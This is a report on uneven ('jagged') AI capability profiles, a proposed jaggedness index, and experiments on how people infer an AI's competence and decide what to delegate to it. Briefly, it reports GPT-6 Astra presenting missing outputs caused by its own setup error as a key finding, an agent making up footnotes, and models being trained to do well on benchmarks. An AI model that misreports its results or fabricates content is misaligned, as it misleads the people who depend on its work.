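# How uneven AI abilities distort public and expert judgments of risk

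## What an uneven capability profile is and how it is measured

The same artificial intelligence (AI) system can outperform specialists at one task and fail at another that most people find easy. Its mix of strengths and weaknesses differs from what people are used to finding in one another. Researchers call such a mix an uneven capability profile, or jaggedness. It affects judgments of risk because most people judge AI by the few things they have seen it do. Someone who happened to see a system's successes and someone who happened to see its failures can reach opposite conclusions about how capable it is, and perhaps about how dangerous it is.

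GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in 2026, is a current example. It scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, according to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave the model a task from its own work, running a small pilot experiment on other AI models. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Astra set the limit on those models' text too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do, although checking whether they had run out of room does not take expertise.

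A capability is what a system can do at a given kind of task. Researchers usually estimate it with a benchmark, a fixed set of test items used to score and compare AI systems. They then compare the result with a human baseline, the score that a defined group of people gets on the same items. The peaks of a profile are the tasks the system does best, and its floor is the level it reaches on the tasks it does worst. Coey (2026), in *On Jaggedness*, defines jaggedness as a pattern of strengths and weaknesses "relative to humans". Without that comparison, it would not seem odd that a machine multiplies better than it folds laundry.

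### From Moravec's paradox to the jagged frontier

In 1988, long before today's systems, the roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out that machines could do very well at some demanding tasks while struggling with seemingly basic ones. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) summarises his point: high-level reasoning took relatively little computation, while low-level perception took a great deal. This became known as Moravec's paradox, and it means that the difficulty of a task for people is a poor guide to its difficulty for machines.

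The term "jagged" dates from 2023, when Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues described a "jagged frontier" in reporting an experiment with consultants. Toner's *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* explains the idea with a diagram by Ethan Mollick, one of Dell'Acqua's co-authors. A line connects tasks that seem about equally hard to a person, while the edge of what AI can do runs well past some of those tasks and stops short of others. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy helped to popularise the word and is associated with the phrase "jagged intelligence".

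Examples of specific AI failures go out of date quickly. The leading models of 2024 answered about half of a set of PhD-level science questions correctly yet, Toner recalls, struggled to tell whether two lines in a picture crossed once or twice. By February 2026, models were struggling with office chores instead. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) notes that models had reached parity with industry experts on GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of realistic professional tasks, but also describes an attempt to have AI agents move a finished piece from Google Docs to a newsletter site. One agent resorted to reading the text screenshot by screenshot, and another copied the main text but made up the footnotes. That weakness is shrinking too. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, taking roughly 40 minutes a task.

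In November 2026, Mollick (2026) wrote in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the jaggedness of Anthropic's newest public model was "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". The remaining lapses were in taste and judgment. When Mollick asked the model to turn a notoriously hard 1941 literature course into something enjoyable, it built an accurate but joyless site that included tests. The model had not noticed the problem, but fixed it within minutes once told. This is one user's impression, and Mollick is unsure whether such a case reflects a weakness of the AI, a difference in taste or a badly specified request, whereas a miscounted line crossing is clearly an error.

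### A score for unevenness

Anecdotes like these do not show whether one system is more uneven than another, or whether unevenness is growing. In January 2026, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a way to quantify unevenness.

The first step is to choose a list of tasks. It might follow human cognitive abilities such as memory and reasoning, or practical skills such as coding and writing, or the uses to which people actually put AI. For each task $i$ the method then needs three figures: the model's score $x_i$, the average human score $\mu_i$, and the human standard deviation $\sigma_i$, which measures how widely people's scores spread around their average. The model's result becomes a number of human standard deviations above or below the human average, clipped at a limit $C$:

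$$z'_i = \max\left(-C,\ \min\left(C,\ \frac{x_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right)\right)$$

With a limit of $C = 3$, a model that beats the average person by forty standard deviations at arithmetic gets a 3. Without the limit, one such task would outweigh all the others.

The full set of clipped scores is the jaggedness profile. The jaggedness index $J$ boils the profile down to its own standard deviation across the $N$ tasks, where $\bar{z}'$ is the mean of the scores:

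$$J = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(z'_i-\bar{z}'\right)^2}$$

$J$ ranges from 0 to $C$. It is 0 when the model is better than people by the same amount on every task, or worse by the same amount on every task, whatever that amount is.

Morris and colleagues apply the method to two Google models and two benchmarks. AIME 2025 is a 15-question mathematics competition for strong school students. The human average was 6.24, with a standard deviation of 3.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20, which is (13.20 − 6.24) / 3.5 = 1.99 standard deviations above the average, or roughly the top 3% of that group. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles on which people averaged 64.2%, with a standard deviation of 22.8 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 41%, which is 1.02 standard deviations below the average, or about the bottom 16%.

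| Model | Maths | Visual reasoning | Mean | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

With two tasks, $J$ is half the distance between the two scores. On these figures, the newer Gemini model is better at both tasks and less jagged. It gained far more on the puzzles, so the gap narrowed and $J$ fell by about 0.60.

### What two tasks cannot show

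Morris and colleagues present the example as an illustration of the method, and it should be treated as no more than that. Results on two tasks do not show how a model would perform on a third. Adding a third task on which Gemini 2.5 Pro performs exactly at the average of its other two results would lower its $J$ from 1.50 to 1.23, even though the model itself had not changed.

The benchmarks also have score ceilings. The maximum on AIME is 15, which is 2.50 on this scale, while a perfect score on the puzzles is only 1.57. A flawless system would therefore have a $J$ of about 0.47 and look mildly jagged, purely because people's scores are distributed differently on the two tests. Gemini 3 Pro was already close to the limit in maths, so further progress there would barely register, and almost any change in the index would have to come from the visual score. That low visual score is now out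 of date, since OpenAI reports 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a later test in the same series.

The choice of human baseline matters at least as much. In the example, the maths scores come from competition entrants, whom the paper treats as experts, while the puzzle scores come from non-experts. Most adults would score close to nothing on AIME. Measured against them, both Gemini models would reach the limit of 3 in maths, and $J$ would be 2.01 for the older model and 1.26 for the newer. $J$ would still fall from one model to the next, but Gemini 3 Pro would be nearly as jagged as its predecessor was when measured against competition entrants.

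Benchmarks that compare AI with paid professionals can disagree just as widely. Within the same year, models matched experts on GDPval, while on the Remote Labor Index most of their work would have been unacceptable to a client. The index consists of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that a project counts as a success only if human evaluators judge it at least as good as a professional's. The best success rate was 2.5% when the index launched in October 2025. By July 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, as Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 464*, but it still failed about five projects in six.

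Even the ranking of the leading models depends on the tasks. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many benchmarks on a single scale. Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 overall, 166 to 164, and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but it trailed in software engineering, 164 to 167.

It is unclear whether AI's abilities are becoming more uneven. Coey argued in May 2026 that the gap between AI's best and worst performance is growing, because the best keeps improving while the worst stays well below human level. The Gemini example suggests the opposite. But Coey offers no measurements, and the Gemini figures rest on two tests, one of which has scores near the maximum. A clipped index would also tend to miss the growth Coey describes, because it doesn't count gains above its cap.

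### People are uneven too

No one is equally good at everything (a brilliant surgeon may be a terrible cook), so Morris and colleagues compare a model with a whole population. The population's average ability still varies from task to task, because some tasks are hard for nearly everyone, but people expect that variation. A model with the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses counts as smooth, and only departures from that pattern count as jaggedness.

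A single person scored the same way would not get a $J$ of 0 either. If people's results on two tasks were unrelated and normally distributed, the difference between a person's two standard scores would have a standard deviation of about 1.41. A $J$ of 0.91 requires a difference of 1.82, and about one person in five would have a difference at least that large. About one in thirty would match Gemini 2.5 Pro's $J$ of 1.50. People who do well on one task tend to do well on others, so such large differences are rarer in reality, but they do occur. $J$ alone therefore cannot distinguish a model's unevenness from the unevenness found in some people. It would help to publish the spread of $J$ among people next to the model's figure, and to use more tasks.

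AI may differ from people more in which strengths and weaknesses it combines than in how far apart they are. Coey grants that people are jagged relative to each other, and worries that AI is jagged "in an alien way" that existing institutions are not ready for. An employer knows roughly what to expect of someone who is good with numbers and bad with clients, but nobody has long experience working with an AI system that solves research mathematics and misreads an empty result.

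### Unreliable, weak, or a different product

Unevenness is a difference in performance between tasks, but people often call AI jagged when they have seen something else, such as inconsistency, where a model answers a question correctly on Monday and wrongly on Tuesday. To measure unevenness, an evaluator has to average the results of repeated attempts at each task. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. For the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it found a mean score of 55%, give or take 3 points, where Anthropic had claimed 65%. Epoch attributed the discrepancy to evaluation settings, such as the wording of the prompt. Ten points is a large difference for the same model on the same questions, and someone who saw only one run under one setting could easily mistake its score for a fact about the model's abilities.

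A low average is separate from unevenness. A system that performs one standard deviation below people on every task has a $J$ of 0, and its users will soon know what to expect of it. Gemini 3 Pro has a higher mean than this hypothetical system, but it is also more uneven.

People's impressions of AI also depend on which product they have used. Someone who tries a free chatbot and reads about the achievements of the best paid model may perceive a huge gap in AI's abilities that neither product has on its own. Even leading models differ a good deal. Clark gives July 2026 results on the Remote Labor Index of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 16.1% for Fable 5. The gap between leading models and free or older products is probably larger.

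The same model can also perform differently depending on the tools and interface around it. The proposed index compares a model without tools to people without tools, but in practice both have calculators and search engines. Morris and colleagues therefore distinguish benchmarked jaggedness from the perceived jaggedness that users encounter, which also depends on the interface and on how well users write their requests. They regard a large gap between the two as a warning that either users cannot get the same performance from the model as its developers can, or the benchmark does not resemble the tasks people usually do. Perceived jaggedness is what matters for how people judge AI, but nobody has measured it yet.

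### Why the profile is uneven

No experiment has isolated the causes, but many authors propose similar ones. The most common explanation is that some answers are easier to check than others. Developers improve models by reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful outputs. A computer can check a sum or run a piece of code automatically, but it cannot do this for a business strategy or, in Toner's example, for a summer's worth of children's camps. Financial incentives also favour code. Epoch AI expects laboratories to put code before prose because the United States has about 1.7 million software engineers with a median pay of $133,000, against around 350,000 writing jobs at roughly half that. Morris and colleagues suggest that a different mix of training data could smooth the profile and that rewards for checkable answers could make it more uneven, but they offer both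 as possibilities to test. Toner adds that some work comes as text a model can read, like a program's source code, while other work depends on knowing which colleague to telephone. The last candidate, which Coey calls the standard answer, is that brains and computers run on different hardware and start with different built-in biases about what to learn, the human ones shaped by evolution. Coey is not fully satisfied with this, because AI has made steady progress on face recognition and language, which evolution favoured too.

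Several of these causes could weaken. Morris and colleagues expect jaggedness to last but say a sufficiently advanced system might train away its own deficits. Toner thinks jaggedness could continue even if AI eventually beats people at most or all things, with some abilities arriving before others.

### Late 2026: top of the benchmarks, short of the job

Epoch AI has recently tried to automate its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the October round in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks covering graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and study design. Each model got roughly the context a new employee would get, its own workspace and Google account, and one attempt at each task, with no human help.

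Epoch graded the results by hand, using the criteria it would apply to an employee's work. A score of 100% would mean that it could safely hand the task over to a model. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 65% each. Hong and colleagues still count this as failure, because any of these pieces would have been rejected or sent back if a human had submitted it. A score of 65% also doesn't mean that the models have overcome two-thirds of the difficulty, since they may have earned the easier points, for instance by proposing promising research directions without turning them into experiments that somebody could run. The models did best at clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis.

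*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported the next round of tests on 17 November. The two models in the title held the top places on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where Fable 5.2 had just set a record of 174, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). None of the six models tested, including these two, met the standard for employees on real Epoch tasks.

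A model can lead the benchmarks and still fall short of what an employer expects of its staff. Hong and colleagues give some reasons why benchmark scores may not match performance at work. Benchmark designers favour tasks that are easy to grade and often set the difficulty to distinguish new models from old ones rather than from people. Developers also sometimes train their models specifically to do well on benchmarks.

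Results on realistic work also depend on the choice of tasks. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology, chosen because frontier models should matter most there. GPT-6.2 Astra came first despite weak software engineering. Epoch's tasks all come from one research organisation, which also did the grading. A single attempt per task, as in the October round, cannot show whether a model is bad at a task or was unlucky. Epoch also removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. This keeps the test hard, but the average then leaves out some of the work Epoch has already begun to hand over to AI.

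## How people infer an AI's ability from its successes and failures

Most people see only a little of what an AI system does, so they have to guess the rest. Competence inference means using an observed success or failure to judge how well an agent will do at other tasks. People constantly make these inferences about one another, and doing so usually serves them well. For example, a teacher who has watched a pupil solve a quadratic equation does not check whether the pupil can add.

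The teacher's shortcut works because pupils mostly find the same things hard. Different things may be hard for an AI system with uneven abilities, so using the same shortcut can lead to badly wrong beliefs about what the system can do.

### One hidden ability

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, formalize the shortcut as what they call the ability model. A person judging an agent assumes that it has a single hidden ability, $\theta$, within a domain such as school mathematics, and that each task has a known difficulty, $\delta$. The agent's chance of success, $p(\theta,\delta)$, rises with ability and falls with difficulty. The idea comes from item response theory, the statistical method that testing bodies use to estimate a student's proficiency from questions of varying difficulty.

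One further assumption does most of the work. Take a stronger agent $\theta'$ and a weaker agent $\theta$, a harder task $\delta'$ and an easier task $\delta$. Then

$$\frac{p(\theta',\delta')}{p(\theta,\delta')} \ge \frac{p(\theta',\delta)}{p(\theta,\delta)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1-p(\theta',\delta')}{1-p(\theta,\delta')} \ge \frac{1-p(\theta',\delta)}{1-p(\theta,\delta)}$$

The first inequality means that the ratio of the stronger agent's success rate to the weaker agent's is higher on hard tasks than on easy ones. The second means that their failure rates are closer together on hard tasks, where even strong agents often fail. A success is therefore stronger evidence of high ability when the task is harder, and a failure is stronger evidence of low ability when the task is easier.

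Suppose an observer thinks an agent is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong agent passes 95% of easy tasks and 60% of hard ones, and a weak agent passes 60% and 10%. The observer then sees the agent fail an easy task. Strong agents do this 5% of the time and weak agents 40% of the time, so the chance that this agent is strong drops to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.05}{0.5 \times 0.05 + 0.5 \times 0.40} = 0.11$$

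Failing a hard task is weaker evidence against an agent than failing an easy one. Strong agents fail hard tasks 40% of the time, so failing one lowers the chance that the agent is strong only to 31%. Succeeding at an easy task raises that chance slightly, to 61%, and succeeding at a hard one raises it to 86%.

### Projecting human difficulty onto AI

This is sound reasoning about people. The trouble with AI lies in $\delta$, since most observers know what people find hard but have little idea what an AI system finds hard. Human projection means filling that gap with the human ordering of tasks. Dreyfuss and Raux write the perceived difficulty of task $t$ for an AI as

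$$\tilde{\delta}^A(t) = \lambda\,\delta^H(t) + (1-\lambda)\,\delta^A(t)$$

where $\delta^H$ is the task's difficulty for people, $\delta^A$ is its true difficulty for the AI, and $\lambda$, the degree of projection, runs from 0 to 1. Take a problem that 80% of people get wrong and that the AI gets wrong 20% of the time. With $\lambda = 0.5$, an observer would expect the AI to get it wrong half the time.

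Dreyfuss and Raux derive the formula by modeling a person who starts with a guess based on human difficulty and adjusts it using a vague impression of the AI. A vaguer impression gives a larger $\lambda$. They decline to call projection a bias, since it may be the best someone with so little information can do. Learning about each kind of task separately would avoid the error but take much longer.

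Now suppose that a task's difficulty for humans has no effect on whether the AI passes it. The AI passes 90% of all tasks if it is strong and 60% if it is weak. A single failure on any task should then lower the chance that it is strong to 20%, and a single success should raise it to 60%. An observer who fully projects human difficulty onto the AI, using the success rates from the earlier example, will reach different probabilities.

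| What the observer sees | Chance the AI is strong, with full projection | Correct chance |
|---|---|---|
| Failure on an easy task | 11% | 20% |
| Failure on a hard task | 31% | 20% |
| Success on an easy task | 61% | 60% |
| Success on a hard task | 86% | 60% |

The gaps widen when the observer predicts the AI's next result. After seeing the AI fail an easy task, the observer expects it to pass 16% of hard tasks, when the correct figure is 66%. After seeing it pass a hard task, the observer expects it to pass 90% of easy tasks, when the correct figure is 78%. The same rule would therefore lead someone to dismiss a useful system after an easy failure and to stop checking a system's work after a hard success.

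### What people expected of ChatGPT

To test whether people project, Dreyfuss and Raux needed tasks whose difficulty for people did not predict an AI's results. They took 414 multiple-choice problems, ranging from fourth grade to high school, from TIMSS, an international series of school tests. Adults on Prolific, a website for paid study participants, attempted random selections of the problems. The researchers measured each problem's human difficulty by the share of people who got it wrong, which ranged from 0 to 92%. They also gave each problem once to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5. It got 82% right, compared with 67% for people, but it failed about one problem in five at every level of human difficulty, including the problems that almost everyone could do.

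In December 2023, 911 people predicted ChatGPT's results and another 222 predicted those of a randomly chosen person. Each participant tried to solve ten problems and estimated the chance that ChatGPT or the person had got each one right, with a bonus for accuracy. The ChatGPT group read nothing about human test-takers, and the other group read nothing about AI.

For every ten points of extra difficulty for humans, participants lowered their estimate by about 6.5 points for a person and 3.2 points for ChatGPT, whose actual results barely changed. Their average estimate for ChatGPT, 80%, was almost exactly right. But they expected about 90% on the easiest problems, which was too high, and 65% on the hardest, which was too low. People can evidently judge a system's overall reliability well and still be wrong about which problems it will fail on.

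The shallower slope for ChatGPT might mean that people project only partly. Or they might project fully but think ChatGPT is good at maths, since a strong agent's results fall off more slowly as problems get harder. To check the second explanation, Dreyfuss and Raux looked at the most optimistic tenth of participants in the group that judged people. The slope for these participants was −0.35, very close to the slope for ChatGPT. The comparison is rough, because anyone whose estimates are all near 100% will have a shallow slope, but it fits the idea that participants treated ChatGPT much like a person who is good at maths.

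In a second part of the experiment, participants estimated the agent's chance of solving a hard problem, saw how it had done on a different problem from either the easiest or the hardest tenth, and then estimated again. As the ability model predicts, a hard success raised expectations of ChatGPT more than an easy success did, and an easy failure lowered them more than a hard failure did. Each extra point of difficulty added 0.164 points to participants' estimates after a success but only 0.076 after a failure. For the problems used, this works out to estimates about 13 percentage points higher after a hard success than after an easy one, and about 5 points higher after a hard failure than after an easy one.

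### Does a triumph outweigh a blunder?

Older research on how people judge one another points to a similar imbalance. In the late 1980s the psychologists John Skowronski and Donal Carlston argued that behaviour shapes an impression more when it better distinguishes one kind of person from another. In judgments of honesty, bad behaviour counts for more, because dishonest people often act honestly but honest people rarely steal. In judgments of ability, good performance counts for more, because a strong chess player may lose when tired but a weak one almost never beats a grandmaster.

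Under both this account and the ability model, a hard success is strong evidence of ability, but the two differ on easy failures. In the worked example, an easy failure shifts the observer's estimate by 39 points, slightly more than the 36 points for a hard success. On Skowronski and Carlston's account, people would be more inclined to excuse the failure as a lapse.

The ChatGPT results favor Skowronski and Carlston's account, though not decisively. The difference between the two slopes is about twice its standard error, so it is probably not due to chance. For human agents, the slopes were 0.205 after a success and 0.159 after a failure, a difference that could easily be noise. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest another explanation. Participants always predicted performance on a hard problem, so a success on another hard problem may have seemed more relevant than a failure on an easy one. Researchers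 could distinguish between the two explanations by also having participants predict performance on easy problems.

The halo effect is a looser kind of inference. In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike reported that when army officers rated their men on physique, intelligence, leadership and character, the ratings for different traits agreed far too closely, as if one general impression had influenced them all. A halo could explain why someone impressed by an AI's essay also trusts its arithmetic. But bad impressions can spread just as good ones do, so the halo effect does not predict that successes will count for more than failures. Nor does it explain why a task's difficulty should matter, unless successes on hard tasks make a better impression, which is close to what the ability model assumes.

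### The same record from an AI, a person or a die

Inferring an AI's ability from its results only makes sense if people see those results as a sign of skill and not of luck. Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, tested whether they do by showing people identical track records and changing only the source. They recruited 900 participants and analysed 810, leaving out the fastest and slowest. Each participant saw 24 sequences of eight successes or failures, and decided after each sequence whether to count on the next outcome being a success. One group learned that the sequences were an AI model's share-price predictions, another that they were a human forecaster's, and a third that they were dice rolls, which counted as successes above a hidden threshold.

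Participants in every group were more likely to expect a success after a mostly successful sequence than after a mostly unsuccessful one. The difference was 61 percentage points for human forecasters, 56 for AI and 30 for dice. Some reaction to the dice was reasonable, because the hidden threshold made success more likely in some sequences than in others. When the successes came late in a sequence, participants watching the dice tended to expect a failure next, but the timing made little difference for the AI or the human forecasters.

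Participants therefore treated the AI's record much more like a person's than a die's. It is less clear whether they treated the AI and the person differently. A simple comparison of the two groups shows no significant difference, but the researchers' regression shows one. The regression accounts for differences in how optimistic participants were, but not in how strongly they reacted to a good record, so it probably overstates the result's precision.

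The experiment did not test projection. Every prediction in a sequence was the same kind of task, so participants had no easy and hard tasks to compare.

### Why projection leads to all or nothing

Dreyfuss and Raux also work out what happens when someone who projects must repeatedly decide which tasks to give an AI. For example, a manager might have two kinds of task, one easy for people and one hard. The manager knows how good the staff are but can learn about the AI only from its results on the tasks it has done.

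Suppose the manager tries the AI only on hard tasks and it beats the staff. A manager who projects completely will conclude that the AI has more ability than the staff and will do better on every task, and so will give it the easy tasks too. If the AI does worse than the staff on the hard tasks, the same reasoning leads the manager to drop it altogether. Using the AI for one kind of task and people for the other is never stable, even when it would give the best results.

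Under full adoption, the manager sees the AI's results on both kinds of task and looks for the single level of ability that fits them best. The manager then gives all the work to the AI if that level is above the staff's, or to the staff if it is below, including the tasks the other does better. Rejection is especially hard to undo, because a manager who doesn't use the AI sees no results that could correct a low opinion of it.

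Dreyfuss and Raux extend the argument to an AI that improves over time. A manager who projects adopts the AI too late and then gives it too much work. The same person can thus dismiss the AI at first and overtrust it later. However, the proof assumes that the manager projects completely and learns only from results. In practice, managers also read reviews, talk to colleagues and notice when the AI keeps failing at one particular job.

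### Morgan and the black box

Dreyfuss and Raux tested the all-or-nothing prediction in August 2024 with a 60-round delegation task. Half the problems were at grade-school level and half were at high-school level. People succeeded on 78% of the grade-school problems and 23% of the high-school problems, while the AI succeeded on 66% of each. In each round, participants gave a problem to a person or the AI and saw whether their choice succeeded. Afterwards they decided who should handle ten more problems of each kind.

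The best choice was to use people for the easy problems and the AI for the hard ones, which would yield about 14.4 correct answers out of 20. Giving everything to the AI would yield 13.2, and giving everything to people would yield 10.1.

The researchers introduced the AI to 59 participants as "Morgan", with a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. For the other 58, they called it a "black box" and avoided describing it in human terms. In the Morgan group, 34% gave everything to the AI, compared with 15% in the black-box group. Only 55% of the Morgan group made the best choice, compared with 73% of the black-box group.

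By the end, participants in the black-box group also no longer assumed that an AI good at one kind of problem must be good at the other. This supports the idea that the plainer presentation reduced projection. But the presentation also lowered their opinion of the AI in general, which alone would make them less likely to hand over everything. The gap in full adoption remained after the researchers adjusted for participants' initial beliefs.

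The groups were small, and 34% and 15% amount to roughly 20 and 9 people. In an earlier round with 309 participants, fewer people also adopted the AI fully with the black box, but the best choice was no more common. Dreyfuss and Raux think many of those participants had not realised how much harder one set of problems was, so the researchers labelled the school levels in the second round. More than half of the Morgan group also chose the mixed arrangement, which a person who projects completely could never settle on, so projection seems to be partial or limited to some people. Giving everything to the AI was also a small mistake here, since participants lost only about one correct answer in 20 by doing so.

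Other research supports part of the explanation. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 470 people without specialist knowledge. Some watched a short video presenting large language models, the systems behind chatbots, as machines, tools or companions, while the rest watched no video. Participants then rated how far the models had each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things or feeling tired. The companion video raised the ratings, and a second study with 604 people found the same. The machine video made people less likely to rely on self-contradictory answers.

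These ratings are more about whether an AI has a mind than about how skilled it is, and someone could believe that a chatbot has intentions without expecting it to find long division hard. Chen and colleagues therefore show that presentation can make an AI seem more human, but not that this makes people expect it to struggle with the tasks humans find hard.

Changing the presentation may also have limited effect on real chatbots, because a developer can remove a chatbot's name and logo but not its use of language. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, distinguish human-like design, which the developer controls, from anthropomorphism, which is how people interpret the system. They argue that fluent language invites a human interpretation even from people who know they are dealing with a computer. Participants in the delegation task,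 by contrast, saw little of the AI beyond its successes and failures.

### Stranger mistakes cost more trust

People also project onto AI their sense of which mistakes are understandable. Dreyfuss and Raux studied this with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData. Dewey matches a parent's question to an answer in a library that humans have checked, so it usually gives sound advice but sometimes answers the wrong question. Asked which car seat to buy, it might explain where in the car to install one or discuss brands of baby food. Neither answer helps, but a person could more easily make the first mistake.

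The researchers chose five pairs of conversations from about 2,200 real ones. In each pair, parents had asked the same thing and received equally useless answers, but other parents had judged one mistake much more reasonable than the other. In the experiment, 905 current or expecting parents saw three good answers followed by two bad ones. About half saw the more reasonable mistakes, and the rest saw the less reasonable ones.

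The strange mistakes reduced participants' estimates of Dewey's accuracy by 80% more than the reasonable ones did, and their trust by 75% more. At the end, participants could choose a link to the chatbot or to a collection of parenting articles. Among those who had seen reasonable mistakes, 49% chose the chatbot, compared with 39% of those who had seen strange ones. Within three weeks, 3.3% of the first group (about 15 people) and 1.3% of the second (about 6) had used it. Because so few people used it, the result for use is much less certain than the result for trust.

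Dreyfuss and Raux argue that the stranger mistakes were no better evidence of poor quality than the reasonable ones, because Dewey groups questions differently than a person would and most of its answers are useful. That is plausible, although participants had no way of knowing how Dewey worked. There is also a practical reason to worry more about the reasonable mistakes. A parent will spot an off-topic answer about baby food at once, but may not notice advice that is on the right subject and subtly wrong.

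### When people see the whole pattern

A more recent experiment found little sign that mistakes on easy tasks discourage people from using an AI tool. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 US adults an AI tool attempting ten diagrams, from simple chains to more complicated layouts. The researchers made the tool fail one, three or five times, on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a 50-cent reward for each success.

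Average bids fell as the number of failures rose, from 27 cents after one failure to 24 after three and 21 after five. Whether the tool had failed on easy or hard diagrams made almost no difference to bids, which averaged 23 cents after easy failures and 25 after hard ones. That gap was not statistically significant, but the researchers had designed the study to detect an effect of about five cents, so it could have missed a smaller one. In a questionnaire, however, easy failures lowered participants' expectations of AI's usefulness slightly more than hard failures did.

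The ability model predicts something close to this result, even though the result seems at first to count against projection. Both groups saw the same ten tasks and the same number of failures. Anyone who saw the tool fail the simplest diagrams, which lowers the estimate of its ability, also saw it succeed on the most complex ones, which raises it. In the worked example, the chance that the agent is strong is 43% after an easy failure and a hard success, and 41% after an easy success and a hard failure. In the Rasch model, a standard form of item response theory, the two effects cancel exactly, and only the total number of successes matters.

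Anthis and colleagues suggest a different explanation, that people may not mind an unusual pattern of failures if they can see it clearly. They point out that nobody distrusts a calculator for being unable to hold a conversation. Failures on the simplest diagrams were about as easy to notice as failures on the most complex ones. They propose testing errors with a less obvious pattern, which they expect would put people off more.

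Under either explanation, uneven abilities distort judgment most when people see only part of an AI's record and so cannot weigh its successes against its failures.

### How far the results apply to current AI

Dreyfuss and Raux's main results come from testing ChatGPT 3.5 on school maths, and they do not present them as a guide to newer models. Repeating the experiment with a 2026 model would be difficult, because a system that solves nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest problems would probably get almost every school problem right. People who projected human difficulty onto it would underestimate it on the hard problems but would rarely see it fail an easy one. A useful replication would need tasks on which current models still fail unpredictably, such as office work on a computer. The diagram experiment does not meet this requirement, because the researchers chose where the tool would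 fail.

Another limitation is that all of these AI experiments, including the one with parents, recruited participants through Prolific, and people who take online studies are probably more familiar with AI than average. This may matter because, in the diagram experiment, people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI bid about nine cents less than other participants after seeing five easy failures. Anthis and colleagues found this difference in an exploratory analysis, and only in the group that saw the most failures, but it fits the idea that people with the vaguest idea of AI project the most.

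## How beliefs about ability decide what AI is used for

People's beliefs about an AI system affect which tasks they give it. Someone who thinks a chatbot is good at summarising meetings but bad at answering clients will give it the meeting notes and write the client emails themselves. The system's results in practice therefore depend on which tasks people choose as well as on its skill. A benchmark gives every model the same questions, so it doesn't measure the effect of that choice.

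Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied this choice with a theory and a large survey in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* Their central idea is the human generalization function, which describes how a person who sees an AI's answer to one question forms a belief about its answer to another. They write it as $b(x \mid x', f)$, the probability a person assigns to model $f$ answering question $x$ correctly after seeing its answer to question $x'$. The definition covers any way of generalizing, sound or unsound, though human projection might explain some of the pattern.

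### Why a better model can do worse in use

Let $t(x,f)$ be 1 if model $f$ answers question $x$ correctly and 0 if it does not. A benchmark score is

$$\sum_x p(x)\,t(x,f)$$

where $p(x)$ is the weight of each question in the test, the same for every model. Performance under human-chosen use is

$$\sum_x h(x \mid f)\,t(x,f)$$

where $h(x \mid f)$ is the share of each question among those that people give to this particular model.

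Suppose one model correctly answers every question that its rival does, and some others too. It can never score lower than the rival on a fixed test, but it can in use, because people may give the two models different questions. If they give the better model only a question it gets wrong, and the weaker model only a question it gets right, the better model scores 0% and the weaker one 100%. This works for any such pair, as long as the better model makes at least one mistake and the weaker one gets at least one question right. But nobody chooses questions like that, so the proof shows only that a reversal is possible.

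Vafa and colleagues also describe a more realistic case, illustrated here with numbers. A narrow model answers 100 arithmetic questions correctly and can do nothing else. A broad model answers the same 100 and another 100 on multivariable calculus, but fails all 100 questions on single-variable calculus, which students normally learn first. People work out what the narrow model can do and use it only for arithmetic. After watching the broad model solve multivariable problems, they assume it can do any maths and give it all 300 questions.

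| | Narrow model | Broad model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions people give it | 100 | 300 |
| Right answers | 100 | 200 |
| Wrong answers | 0 | 100 |
| Share right in use | 100% | 67% |
| Value if a wrong answer costs $c$ | 100 | 200 − 100$c$ |

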